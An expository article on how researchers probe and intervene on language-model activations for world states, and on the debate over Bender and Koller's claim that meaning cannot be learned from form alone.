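# World states inside language models and the claim that meaning cannot be learned from form

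## How researchers look for a world state inside a language model

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict text. Since the early 2020s, researchers have searched inside these models for information about the situations that texts describe, including facts that the texts don't state. For example, if a text says that a chest holds only an old key and that Anna then takes the key, the chest is now empty, even though the text doesn't say so. This limits what can sensibly come next, since Anna cannot then take an apple out of the chest. The facts that hold at a given point in a text or a game make up its world state. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, Li, Nye and Andreas (2021) introduced their experiments with a similar text and found that two language models carry such facts in their internal computations.

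Researchers disagree about what the finding means. In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on form, the observable marks of language without the things they are about, cannot learn meaning. Li and colleagues offered their results as an empirical response, arguing that a model whose internal numbers encode that the chest is empty has, in a narrow sense, a model of meaning. A sceptic can accept the measurements but reply that the model may have learned only another regularity of form. People rarely write about taking apples out of empty chests, so a program needs some record of which chests are empty to predict text well. Both sides argue from the same kinds of experiment, which rely on two tools, the probe and the intervention.

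### What a language model computes

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm compares these probabilities with the actual next token. If the model gave that token probability p, the error is −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. The algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of stored numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the error. This procedure, repeated over an enormous number of tokens, is called next-token prediction. The training data contain only tokens, with no separate labels for facts such as whether a chest is empty.

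Between the incoming tokens and the outgoing forecast, the model computes many intermediate numbers, its activations. The weights stay the same once training ends, while the activations differ from text to text. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token begins as a list of numbers, its embedding, and a stack of layers then revises the list. Pythia-160M, a small model common in research, has 12 layers and 768 numbers per token. A layer adds two terms to what it receives, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of these models:

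new activations = old activations + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the numbers at each position separately. After a few layers, the activations at "key" in the second sentence can contain information about the chest mentioned in the first. In a model that processes text from left to right, the activations at a position depend only on that token and the earlier ones, so they can indicate that the chest is empty only once the text has said that Anna took the key.

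### Probes

No activation is labelled as representing an empty chest, so to find out whether the activations contain that fact, researchers train a second, much smaller program, called a probe, to read it from them. They run the finished model on many texts whose world states they know, often because a simulator produced both the texts and the states. They record the activations at a chosen layer and position and pair each recording with the true answer. The model's weights stay frozen. The researchers fit the probe on some of the recordings and test it on the rest, the held-out data, so that it cannot succeed by memorising particular texts.

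A linear probe scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, then picks the answer with the highest score. The scores are Wh + b, where h is the list of activations, and W and b are the weights and constants learned by fitting the probe. A nonlinear probe first passes the activations through one or more hidden layers of its own, so it can detect combinations that no weighted sum captures, such as whether two activations have the same sign.

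In an invented game, a counter starts on the first of three squares in a row. The symbol R moves it one square right, L moves it one square left, and moves off either end are illegal. A small network trains only on lists of legal moves and learns to predict the next symbol, much as Othello-GPT did with moves from the board game Othello. The lists never give the counter's position. After R R L R, the counter is on square 3, so the next move must be L.

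Suppose the middle layer of this network has two activations, u and v. A researcher runs 1,000 lists through the network, uses the rules to work out the true square for each, and fits a linear probe on 800 of them. The fitted scores are −u − 1 for square 1, 0 for square 2 and u − 1 for square 3, and the probe picks the square with the highest score. For R R L R the network computes u = 1.9 and v = 0.4, so the scores are −2.9, 0 and 0.9, and the probe correctly picks square 3. The probe picks square 1 when u is below −1, square 3 when u is above 1, and square 2 when u is between them. It does not use v. If the probe is right on 196 of the 200 held-out lists, its accuracy is 98%, and the researcher can report that the counter's position is linearly decodable from this layer.

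### What a high score can mean

How to interpret that 98% depends on what it is compared with. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews criticisms of the method, and several of them are about which comparison to use.

A probe may calculate the world state itself, even if the model does not. The list R R L R determines where the counter is, so a powerful enough probe could calculate the position from any activations that preserve the list. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a test for this. They trained probes on the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to give each word one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For a control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict it. Because ELMo cannot have learned these random labels,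 a probe can predict them only by memorising which label goes with which word.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes score almost the same on the real task. However, the large nonlinear probe is nearly as good at memorising a meaningless list as at finding parts of speech, so its 97.3% is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang call the difference in the last column selectivity, and it is a good reason to prefer linear probes. But a linear probe will miss a fact if the model encodes it in a way that no weighted sum recovers. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word grammatically depends, Hewitt and Liang's most accurate probes were nonlinear even after tuning for selectivity.

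Control tasks suit properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. World states raise the same difficulty. Li and colleagues used a rough equivalent in their experiments on texts in which someone drains, pours and mixes coloured liquids in beakers. They trained probes to read the contents of one beaker from the words that introduced another. These probes did barely better than guessing each beaker's most common final contents, which suggests that the linear probes were not computing the answer by themselves.

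Another problem is that untrained networks also score well. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that networks with random weights did "strikingly well" on grammatical probing tasks, although the effect vanished when they gave the probes less training data. Hewitt and Liang placed an untrained network on top of ELMo's basic word representations, and a linear probe still reached 96.3% accuracy on parts of speech. Random layers scramble their input without destroying it, and a word's identity is already a strong clue to its part of speech. ELMo's own second layer had only slightly higher accuracy, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 20.6 for the untrained network. The probe on the trained layer evidently relied less on recognising individual words.

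The usual remedy is to run the same probe on untrained copies of the network and report the difference in performance, which depends on the property being probed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a comparison between BERT, a widely studied language model, and 100 copies with fresh random weights. Probes for whether a film review was positive beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the real BERT, but a statistical test found no significant difference between them and probes on the random copies at any layer. In Pythia-160M, probes for the latitude and longitude of named places did clearly better on the trained model's final layers than the random baseline. The embeddings alone, before any layer had acted on them, gave an R² of about 0.45 (where 1 is perfect prediction).

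For the beaker texts, the gap between trained and untrained models depends on how accuracy is counted. A linear probe on T5, one of the two models that Li and colleagues tested, got every fact right for 75.5% of beakers. A probe on an untrained network got 64.9%, and assuming that each beaker still held its original contents gave 62.7%. The probe got every beaker right at once in 14.3% of cases with the trained model and 0.4% with the untrained one. Training improved the results, but most of the 75.5% could be reached without it. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, uses "floor" for the level that simple features of the input already reach, and "headroom" for the distance from that floor to the best possible prediction.

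In the three-square game, the counter's square is always one plus the number of Rs minus the number of Ls, so a linear probe given only those two counts would score 100%. The 98% scored by a probe on the network's middle layer would therefore not be evidence that the network had computed anything beyond a tally.

### Interventions

Even when a probe's result holds up in these comparisons, it shows only that the information is present in the activations, not that later layers use it. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still detect the property in the activations.

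An intervention tests whether the network uses the information a probe reads. Researchers change the activations in the middle of a computation, let the remaining layers run, and look at what happens to the output. In the three-square game, a researcher feeds in R R L R and, at the middle layer, replaces u = 1.9 with u = −1.9. The probe now gives square 1, although the list of moves is the same and only L is legal after it. If the later layers take the counter's position from u, the network's forecast should switch to R, the only legal move from square 1. If the forecast remains L, the probe could read the position from u, but the forecast did not depend on u. A careful researcher also changes v by the same amount, 3.8, to check whether other changes of that size flip the forecast too.

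Barez and colleagues describe several ways to make such a change. One adds a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations, which pushes them toward a chosen answer. Another, activation patching, copies in part of the activations from a run on a different input. For example, the value of u from R R L L, which ends on square 1, could replace the value from R R L R. A third removes the probe's direction from the activations by subtracting the part that lies along it.

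Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, describe an early success with a network that predicted Amazon reviews one character at a time. Its developers found a single activation that tracked whether the review so far was favourable. When they held that activation at zero, the network produced negative text, and when they held it at one, it produced positive text. The activation therefore controlled the sentiment of the output in the direction they expected from reading it, though it did not determine which character came next.

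Results from deletion are harder to interpret. Suppose that u and v in the three-square network both encoded the position. Deleting u would disable the original probe, but a new probe could read the position from v. The forecasts would collapse if the later layers used u and stay the same if they used v, but in both cases the network would still encode the position. In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) found this pattern in networks that keep track of a running state, such as the depth of nested brackets. Deleting one direction reduced a bracket-tracking transformer's accuracy by close to a third, but a new probe fitted to the altered activations was as accurate as before.

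Jiang therefore deleted one direction after another until no linear probe could beat chance, and compared the damage with that from deleting equally many random directions. This reduced the accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while the random deletions reduced it by less than 3%. Deleting a single direction had reduced one pretrained model's accuracy by just 0.02%, which a researcher might easily have taken as proof that the model did not use the information. The stricter procedure still removes only what a linear probe can find, so information encoded nonlinearly could remain. Interventions can also make a model appear to use a feature when it does not. Earlier work by Makelov and colleagues, which Jiang cites, showed that altering part of the activations can shift the output as though a feature had changed, when the effect actually comes through a pathway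 that is normally dormant.

Finally, as Belinkov points out, researchers must decide in advance what to probe for, and they may give it a name that implies more than the experiment can support. In the three-square game, the counter is on square 1 exactly when only R is legal, on square 3 exactly when only L is legal, and on square 2 exactly when both are. A network that records the counter's position would therefore get the same probe score as one that records the legal next symbols, and would respond in the same way to the change in u. To tell them apart, researchers need a game or a text in which different world states allow the same next moves.

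## The claim that meaning cannot be learned from form alone

The claim that meaning cannot be learned from form alone is older than most of the experiments on world states. Bender and Koller (2020) defended it in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) with an argument about what text contains, and did not examine any model's activations. At the time, researchers and journalists often wrote that models such as BERT understood language, which Bender and Koller thought was wrong in principle.

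### Form, meaning and communicative intent

Bender and Koller count bytes in a file and movements of the mouth as form, as well as marks on a page. Meaning, in their sense, connects form to something outside language. People speak in order to inform someone, ask for something or just be sociable, and Bender and Koller call this purpose the communicative intent. They define meaning as a set of pairs:

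M ⊆ E × I

Here E is the set of expressions and I the set of communicative intents. A pair (e, i) belongs to M if people can use the expression e to evoke the intent i. Understanding means recovering i from e. The intent behind "Open the window!" concerns a physical window in the speaker and listener's surroundings, but intents can also concern abstract worlds, such as bank accounts, computer file systems or a situation the speaker has made up. The board in a game of Othello would presumably count as such a world too.

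A second relation, C, pairs each expression with its conventional meaning, which stays the same across all its uses. "It's cold in here" has the same conventional meaning whether the speaker wants someone to shut the window or is praising a wine cellar. A listener recovers this meaning first, then works out the intent from the situation and from guesses about what the speaker has in mind. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) traces a similar distinction, between linguistic meaning and speaker meaning, to the tradition of the philosopher Paul Grice. Bender and Koller leave the choice of theory open and require only that conventional meaning have an interpretation, for example a way of testing it for truth against a model of the world.

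The argument is that both relations consist of pairs, and the training data contain only the first member of each pair, the expression. A learner therefore lacks the evidence to work out what the expressions are paired with. More text doesn't help, since it only adds expressions.

### The octopus and the Java program

Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. He knows no English and can't see either island, but he is very good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then he cuts the cable and answers A himself.

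O can handle small talk. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, he can only reuse what B said in reply to similar messages, perhaps "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept this because she assumes the writer means something by it. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a few sticks and asks how to make a weapon from them. O can't help, because he would need to connect the words to real objects and reason about those objects.

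Bender and Koller also gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. One of its replies was to place the sticks over your head. When they asked it to continue "Three plus five equals", four of its five completions gave a wrong number and the other gave none. They wrote that such problems were beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, any pure language model. That claim was wrong. *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020), an essay on the debate, reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen got correct answers to arithmetic questions from GPT-3, a larger model trained in the same way.

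Another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments is closer to the work on world states. A language model is trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but sees no compiler and no sample inputs or outputs. It must then execute a program. Bender and Koller take the meaning of a Java program to be the function from its inputs to its outputs, so a system that has learned what Java means can run Java. They concede that the test is unfair but say that is their point, since code alone "does not include information on how to execute" it. Researchers have since trained a model on small programs and looked for the program states inside it, as described below.

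### What the argument allows

Bender and Koller expect language models to learn a lot, including grammar, similarities between words, and perhaps even diagrams of which word plays which role in a sentence. They wrote that BERT had probably learned something about meaning, but only an incomplete reflection of it.

They also limit the claim to systems trained only on string prediction. A model may learn some aspects of meaning from text paired with photographs, dialogues marked as successful or unsuccessful, or sentence pairs with a label indicating that one follows from the other, all of which contain more than form. Many current chatbots receive further training on images and human ratings, so strictly the claim covers only the first stage of their training.

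The argument could be read in two ways. On a strong reading, a model can't learn to record whether a chest is empty, because text holds no information about the situations it describes. On a weak reading, the model may well learn to record this, but the record isn't meaning.

The Java example favours the strong reading. After the lines x = 3 and x = x + 1, x is 4, and a system has to keep track of this value to run the program. If the code contains no information about execution, a model trained on it could get such values right only by luck.

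Most of the rest favours the weak reading. Bender and Koller say that whatever O learns reflects the intents of A and B, and they set no limit on how detailed this reflection could be. They also answer the objection that a network's internal representations might be meanings. They say these representations capture some aspects of meaning, such as similarity, but are neither conventional meanings, because they lack interpretations, nor communicative intents, because they aren't enough to build a coconut catapult. All of this is compatible with a probe detecting from the activations that a chest is empty.

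The experiments bear most directly on the argument's requirement of an interpretation. A probe that maps activations to squares on a board provides an interpretation of a kind, which could be used to check whether "square 3 is occupied" is true. But the researcher supplied that mapping, using labels that the model never saw in training, so a defender of the weak reading can say that the interpretation belongs to the researcher. Deciding whether anything in the model fixes the interpretation independently requires a theory of reference.

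The weak reading is still more than a definition, because Bender and Koller predict that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". Koller repeated this in the online chat at the 2020 conference where they presented the paper, saying, in a remark Michael quotes, that unrestricted communication would eventually expose a learner that had only seen form. World states are some evidence against this prediction, because a model that uses its record of the chest to choose its next words avoids one kind of mistake that would expose it. But no number of avoided mistakes can refute the prediction, because Koller said only that exposure would happen eventually.

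Bender and Koller treat another possible counterexample similarly. They admit that it would seem to contradict their conclusion if a system trained only on separate texts in two languages learned to translate as well as one trained on matched translations. But they suggest that this result might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If they can respond this way, it is hard to say which behaviour would be evidence against their conclusion.

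Bender has kept to this position. In slides for a talk to linguists, Bender (2024) described a language model as a model of how word forms are distributed in text, which gives clues to similarity of meaning but "nothing like understanding". Bender (2026) summarised the octopus story by saying that a learner with access only to form learns only patterns in form. Neither remark is about a particular experiment on world models, and both are consistent with the weak reading. Under that reading, a board state recovered from lists of moves can itself be a pattern in form.

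### What a learner can get from assertions

The Java code on GitHub also includes unit tests, which are short pieces of code that check other code. A test might assert that a function for doubling numbers returns 8 when given 4. Bender and Koller concede that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from such tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. They call this partial grounding, meaning that the system has some connection to what the code is about.

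Michael doubts that the developer has to do anything. Suppose a model has to continue the text "assertEquals(f(x),". In most cases the next token is the value of f at x, so predicting it well amounts to running the function. The model encounters this problem in ordinary training, without anyone pointing out that tests are special.

Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked whether clues like this could ever be enough. They replaced the training text with an oracle, an imaginary source of perfect answers. The learner picks two expressions and a context, which is the text on either side of them, and the oracle returns whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. This provides more information, and more reliable information, than real code, where programmers test only some things and sometimes make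 mistakes.

The learner uses the oracle to turn each expression into a representation. A second program then receives two representations and a context, and decides whether the two expressions have the same value in that context. It can't consult the oracle, so it depends on what the representations contain, somewhat like a probe. Merrill and colleagues say that a class of languages can be emulated if a single pair of such programs always gets the right answer for every language in the class. This is less than meaning in Bender and Koller's sense. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning consists in picking out objects in the world, a system without grounding lacks it. They ask only whether the system could reproduce the relations between meanings, above all sameness of value.

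A learner can represent meaning by asking an oracle whether expressions are equal if the language is strongly transparent, which means that an expression has the same value in every context where it can occur. Sums of whole numbers are an example, because 2+6 is 8 wherever it appears. The learner goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, asks the oracle whether each one equals the target expression, and uses the position of the first match as the target's representation.

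Suppose the list begins with the digits 0 to 9 in order, followed by longer strings. For 2+6 the first match is 8, the ninth entry, so the representation is 9. For 3+5 it is also 9, while for 2+5 the first match is 7 and the representation is 8. The second program only has to compare these numbers. The search always ends because the list contains the target expression itself. One match is enough because two expressions that are equal in one context are equal in all contexts. The learner ends up with the correct groups of equal sums without being told that 8 can count things in the world, such as a spider's legs.

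Variables break this condition, since x + 6 is 8 after x = 2 and 9 after x = 3. Merrill and colleagues constructed a family of small programs to show that emulation can then fail. Each program defines a function, leq(), which returns True if a number n is less than M, and then prints the result. The number n is written in the program and varies between programs. M has the same value m throughout a language, but it is never stated in the programs and may be infinite. To emulate the language, the learner has to represent leq() and True so that the second program can tell, for every n, whether they are equal.

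Suppose that the learner asks about n = 1, n = 5 and n = 100, and the oracle answers each time that leq() equals True. The answers fit a language with infinite m, but they also fit one where m is 101:

| n | leq() if m is 101 | leq() if m is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True |
| 5 | True | True |
| 100 | True | True |
| 101 | False | True |

Since the oracle's answers are the same in both languages, the learner produces the same representations in both. The second program must therefore give the same verdict at n = 101, and this verdict is wrong in one of the languages. Asking more questions doesn't solve the problem, because whenever the learner stops, there is a language in which m is one more than the largest n it asked about.

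This proof is narrower than the title of the paper suggests. It shows only that the learner fails on one class of languages with context-dependent expressions. It also depends on allowing m to be infinite. If m had to be finite, the learner could try 0, 1, 2 and so on until the oracle answered that leq() no longer equals True, and it would then know m. Merrill and colleagues note that if n has an upper limit, a learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range. For numbers up to a million, this takes about 20 questions. Their definition of emulation allows no errors, and they leave an approximate version to future work.

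Grounding would not help here either. A learner that could run the programs would see them print True for n = 1, 5 and 100, which the oracle had already revealed, so it still could not tell whether m is 101 or infinite. The theorem is therefore about the limits of finite evidence, which also apply to a system with access to the world unless someone tells it m. This makes the theorem weak support for the idea that form in particular prevents a system from learning meaning.

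Merrill and colleagues sketch an English version, in which "There is a number" is followed by a statement that some n is less than it. They say they prove nothing about natural languages. In their formal model, the value of an expression depends only on the surrounding text. In English, the meaning of a word like "that" can depend on what the speaker is pointing at, which they expect to make learning harder.

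### Where the two sides talk past each other

Michael thinks that much of the argument over the octopus came from treating the story as an exam. Branwen, after some coaxing, got reasonable advice about the bear from GPT-3, and many readers asked whether B would have done any better. Bender replied in the conference chat that it didn't really matter whether O could fool A. The story was supposed to show what is missing from O's input. Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines think with a test of behaviour. Critics in his tradition find little to discuss in Bender's reply, because they see no further fact about whether O understands if its messages are as good as B's.

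Some of the disagreement is about the word "meaning". The computational linguist Christopher Manning called the view that words need referents in the world "a narrow position" and argued for a broader sense of meaning. The blog post *uncle noam got it wrong in new york* (2023) quotes his comments from a magazine profile of Bender. Bender and Koller had foreseen Manning's objection and answered that a definition without the link to something outside language would ignore a core function of language, conveying communicative intents.

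Michael's own objection doesn't depend on the definition. A system may be able to learn about something that is absent from its data. In a hidden Markov model, for instance, an unseen state changes from step to step and produces the observed symbols. A program can sometimes recover these states from the symbols alone. It might find that there are two states and how often each follows the other, but not that one is rain and the other sunshine. Someone still has to supply the names, but that is a small addition to what the program has already learned. Michael adds that the program has a big advantage here, because the kind of process is specified in advance.

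Michael then supposes that the octopus, O, has learned from the messages where every colour word lies on scales such as light to dark and warm to cool, without knowing what any of these terms refer to. O comes ashore, and A shows him what light, dark, warm and cool look like. O can now use "lavender" correctly, although nobody has shown him anything lavender. Michael says O learned the word "partly underwater, and partly on land." Bender said something similar in the chat, that a learner with a small initial connection to the world could in principle learn a lot by combining it with the patterns in language.

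If that is right, the important question is how much demonstration the octopus needs. In probing experiments, the labelled examples used to fit a probe play much the same part as A's demonstrations on the beach. If a simple probe needs only a few of them to read a whole board from the activations, the model had already learned most of the structure from form. If it takes thousands of examples, or a powerful probe, more of the structure may have been learned in fitting the probe. Neither result would refute Bender and Koller's claim that the octopus didn't know what "lavender" meant before he came ashore.

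Michael also defends them on one point, arguing that the facts researchers sometimes say a language model stores could equally be claims that encyclopedias often make, or things that most people believe. These overlap heavily with the truth and with each other, and nothing in next-token prediction singles out the true ones. The user has to decide which of them to ask for. A probe trained on sentences labelled true and false has the same weakness if nearly all the true sentences are also widely believed.

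## The claim that models trained on text represent the situations they read about

Bender and Koller presented their octopus thought experiment at the 2020 annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. At the next meeting, in August 2021, Li and colleagues presented what they called "an empirical response to these arguments". They asked whether language models work well only because they have learned which words tend to occur together, or also because they represent the situations that texts describe.

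The case for this claim starts from what coherent writing requires, as in the story of Anna and the emptied chest. Suppose that a simple probe can read the facts implied by such a story from a model's activations, and that changing the activations changes what the model writes next. Training on form alone has then produced a representation that holds separate facts about separate things and that a researcher can query and edit, which is most of what linguists expect of a world model. Li and colleagues concluded that training appears to yield "not just models of linguistic form, but models of meaning". They qualified this with "in this narrow sense", referring to the sense of meaning used in a theory called dynamic semantics.

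### Meaning as a change in information

In many theories, the meaning of a sentence is the conditions under which it is true. In dynamic semantics, which linguists and logicians have developed since the early 1980s, it is how the sentence changes a listener's information. *Arguing About Dynamic Meaning* (Stokhof, 2014) quotes the logician Frank Veltman's slogan that knowing what a sentence means is knowing how it changes the information state of a listener who accepts it.

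An information state is the set of situations compatible with the text so far. In a story about a chest, a key and an apple, the key may be in the chest or not, and the apple may be in the chest, somewhere else or eaten. Before the story begins, the information state contains all six possible situations. The first sentence, "The only thing in the chest is an old key", eliminates every situation in which the key is elsewhere or the apple is in the chest. Two situations remain, one in which the apple is somewhere else and one in which someone has eaten it. It is now true that the chest contains the key, because it does in both situations. The claim that the chest contains the apple is false in both, although the sentence doesn't mention apples. Whether anyone has eaten the apple is still unknown.

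The next sentence, "Anna takes the key", moves the key from the chest to Anna in both situations and eliminates neither. The chest is then empty in both, so it is true that the chest is empty. According to the theory, the meaning of "Anna takes the key" is this operation, a function from information states to information states. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Semantics* (2010) explains, the idea draws heavily on programming languages, where a statement such as z = x changes the state of the computer's memory. Bender and Koller's own definition of a Java program's meaning was similar, a function from inputs to outputs.

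If sentence meanings are operations of this kind, a language model could have some of them without having seen a chest. It would need internal states that correspond to information states, and reading a sentence would have to change those states as the theory describes. Li and colleagues hypothesized that language models have such states for a limited class of texts.

Dynamic semantics supports Li and colleagues less than it may seem to. They compare their findings to the simplest parts of discourse representation theory, which the philosopher Hans Kamp introduced in 1981. In Kamp's theory, a reader builds a representation of the text, and the theory then fits this representation into a model of the world to give it truth conditions. Stokhof argues that, strictly speaking, only the fitting is semantic interpretation. On this account, a network that builds the right representation has completed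 only the step before interpretation. Veltman's version suits Li and colleagues better because it treats a sentence's meaning as the update it makes to a listener's information state. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the framework takes the meaning of a word like "horse" as given and doesn't explain what it takes for someone to have the concept. It also leaves open whether information states are entirely inside the listener or include the surroundings. Someone who agrees with Bender and Koller can therefore accept dynamic semantics and still ask what makes a pattern of activations represent chests.

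### Beakers and rooms

The versions of BART and T5 in the study have 139 million and 220 million weights, very small by current standards. Both have an encoder, which turns a text into activations, and a decoder, which writes new text from those activations. In pretraining, they learned to restore pieces removed from ordinary text. Attention in the encoder runs in both directions, so the activations at the beginning of a text can reflect sentences that come later. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned both models, which means they trained them further, on text from two small worlds.

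Each Alchemy text describes seven beakers of coloured liquid. It begins with a list of their contents in a fixed format ("the first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 1 red", and so on) and continues with instructions, written by people, to drain, pour or mix. There were 3,657 sequences of instructions for training and 245 for testing. The models learned to predict the next instruction. The dataset also records each beaker's contents after every instruction, but the models never received these records. Because the list gives all the starting contents and every instruction has a definite result, the information state always contains exactly one situation. Alchemy therefore tests whether a model follows changes, but not whether it represents uncertainty.

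TextWorld generates text adventure games. Li and colleagues trained the models on 4,000 playthroughs, each containing a room description, the player's commands and the game's replies. The room layout stayed the same while the objects varied, and the test worlds did not appear in training. A fact in TextWorld can be true, false or unknown, for example when it concerns the contents of a drawer the player has not opened. To decide which facts were unknown, Li and colleagues trained another copy of BART to list the true facts from a transcript, and they labelled a fact unknown if this model was not confident about it. The correct answers in TextWorld therefore depend partly on what a language model can infer.

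### The three parts of the probe

Suppose the text lists the seven beakers, with 1 red in the second, and then has the instruction to drain the second beaker. To find out what the encoder's activations contain about that beaker, the probe goes through three steps:

1. The *proposition embedder* takes each possible answer, such as "the second beaker has 1 red", runs it through the same encoder and averages the activations of its tokens. Every possible answer becomes one list of numbers.
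2. The *localizer* picks out where to look in the text. In Alchemy it takes the eight tokens in the opening list that describe the second beaker and averages their activations.
3. The *classifier* transforms this average with learned weights and compares the result with each possible answer. The answer with the highest score wins.

If h is the average from the text and e(p) is the list of numbers for the answer p, the score is

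score(p) = e(p) · (Wh + b)

where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products. Fitting the probe changes only W and b. In TextWorld, the localizer averages over every mention of an object, and the classifier chooses between true, false and unknown.

The opening list gives the second beaker's contents as "1 red" whatever happens afterwards. If the probe predicts that the beaker is empty, the encoder must have carried information from the later instruction back to its representation of the words that introduced the beaker.

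The probe also relies on the language model to encode the possible answers. When Li and colleagues instead described the answers to BART's probe with a hand-made code for position, colour and amount, the share of correct beakers fell from 75.0% to 45.7%, even though they trained a small extra network to convert the code. BART's record of the beakers is evidently much easier to read when BART encodes the possible answers than when a person designs the code.

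The table shows how often the probe got every fact right, both for complete states and for single beakers or TextWorld entities (objects and pairs of objects).

| | Alchemy, complete states | Alchemy, beakers | TextWorld, complete states | TextWorld, entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 14.3% | 75.5% | 53.8% | 96.9% |
| BART | 7.6% | 75.0% | 48.7% | 95.2% |
| T5 without fine-tuning | 4.3% | 74.1% | 38.9% | 94.3% |
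| Fine-tuned without pretraining | 1.5% | 62.8% | 14.4% | 81.2% |
| Untrained network | 0.4% | 64.9% | 11.3% | 74.5% |
| Assume no change | 0.0% | 62.7% | 9.7% | 74.1% |
| Most common final state | 0.0% | 32.4% | 1.8% | 81.8% |

In Alchemy, T5's probe gets the complete state right 14.3% of the time, which is about what one would expect from its score on single beakers. If it gets each of seven beakers right 75.5% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all seven right 14% of the time (0.755⁷). Assuming no change scores 0% because it fails whenever an instruction has changed even one beaker, so the probe's lead over that baseline is less impressive than it looks. Still, the probe must have got at least one changed beaker right in every complete state it got right.

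Fine-tuning contributes little to the beaker score. Without it, T5's result drops by only 1.4 points, while a network with fine-tuning but no pretraining does no better than assuming that nothing changed. Fine-tuning matters more for complete states, where T5's score in Alchemy falls by more than two thirds without it. This dependence hardly affects the dispute with Bender and Koller, since fine-tuning also used only text, but it weakens the idea that ordinary web pages had already taught T5 to keep good track of several beakers at once.

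### Emptying a second beaker

To test whether the decoder uses this information, Li and colleagues changed the activations. They wrote two texts with the same opening list. The first ended with an instruction to empty beaker 1, and the second with an instruction to empty beaker 2. They encoded both texts, then copied the activations of the words that introduce beaker 2 from the second encoding into the first. The resulting encoding matched no actual text. If the decoder uses the activations at those words to determine what a beaker contains, it should now write as though both beakers were empty, with no instruction to drain, pour or mix from either.

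The table shows how often T5's next instruction was consistent with each beaker being empty.

| Encoding given to the decoder | Beaker 1 empty | Beaker 2 empty | Both empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text that drains beaker 1 | 93.0% | 40.8% | 37.9% |
| Text that drains beaker 2 | 37.9% | 87.2% | 29.1% |
| Mixture of the two | 86.8% | 84.5% | 75.4% |

BART's output was consistent with both beakers being empty 20.4% and 16.1% of the time for the two original texts, and 57.7% of the time after the swap. Li and colleagues swapped the activations of words that were identical in the two texts, so only the later instruction's effect on those activations can explain the increase. This goes further than the probe because it shows that the decoder uses information stored at beaker 2's description, and that this information affects what it writes about beaker 2 in particular.

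But both instructions were to drain a beaker completely. Kim and Schuster (2023), in *Entity Tracking in Language Models*, therefore object that the experiment shows only that the word "drain" affected the model's representation of the description, not that this representation encodes the beaker's contents. Encoding "drained" and encoding "contains nothing" would have the same effect here. An experiment could distinguish them by using an instruction that takes one unit from a beaker holding three, or pours green liquid into it. A model that encodes the contents should then write instructions that suit the new amount or colour. Li and colleagues didn't try this, so their intervention shows only that information about emptying affects the output.

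### How much of the score comes from change

Kim and Schuster also reanalysed the probe's answers in Alchemy. An instruction affects at most two of the seven beakers, so most beakers are the same at the end as at the start. Reading those requires no tracking, because the answer is written in the opening list. Another quarter of the beakers started with liquid and ended up empty, and Kim and Schuster argue that an instruction like "Drain the fourth beaker" usually gives these away on its own, whatever the beaker held before. They called both groups trivial and scored the rest separately:

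| Beakers | Share of cases | Probe correct |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged, or empty at the end | 87.6% | 86.8% |
| Changed and still holding liquid | 12.4% | 3.1% |

The beakers that had changed and still held something contributed less than half a percentage point to the overall score. An error analysis in Li and colleagues' appendix is consistent with this. BART's probe was wrong about 13.3% of unchanged beakers and 44.6% of changed ones. In every error, it predicted either that the beaker still had its starting contents (36.8% of errors) or that it was empty (63.2%). The probe had in effect learned to detect whether someone had emptied a beaker, and otherwise predicted the original contents.

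This is a serious problem for the study's main claim. In the story about Anna, a reader can work out that the chest is empty only by combining facts from two sentences, that the key was the only thing in it and that Anna took the key. "Drain the fourth beaker" requires no such combination. The Alchemy results are therefore weakest on the kind of inference that Li and colleagues used to introduce their argument.

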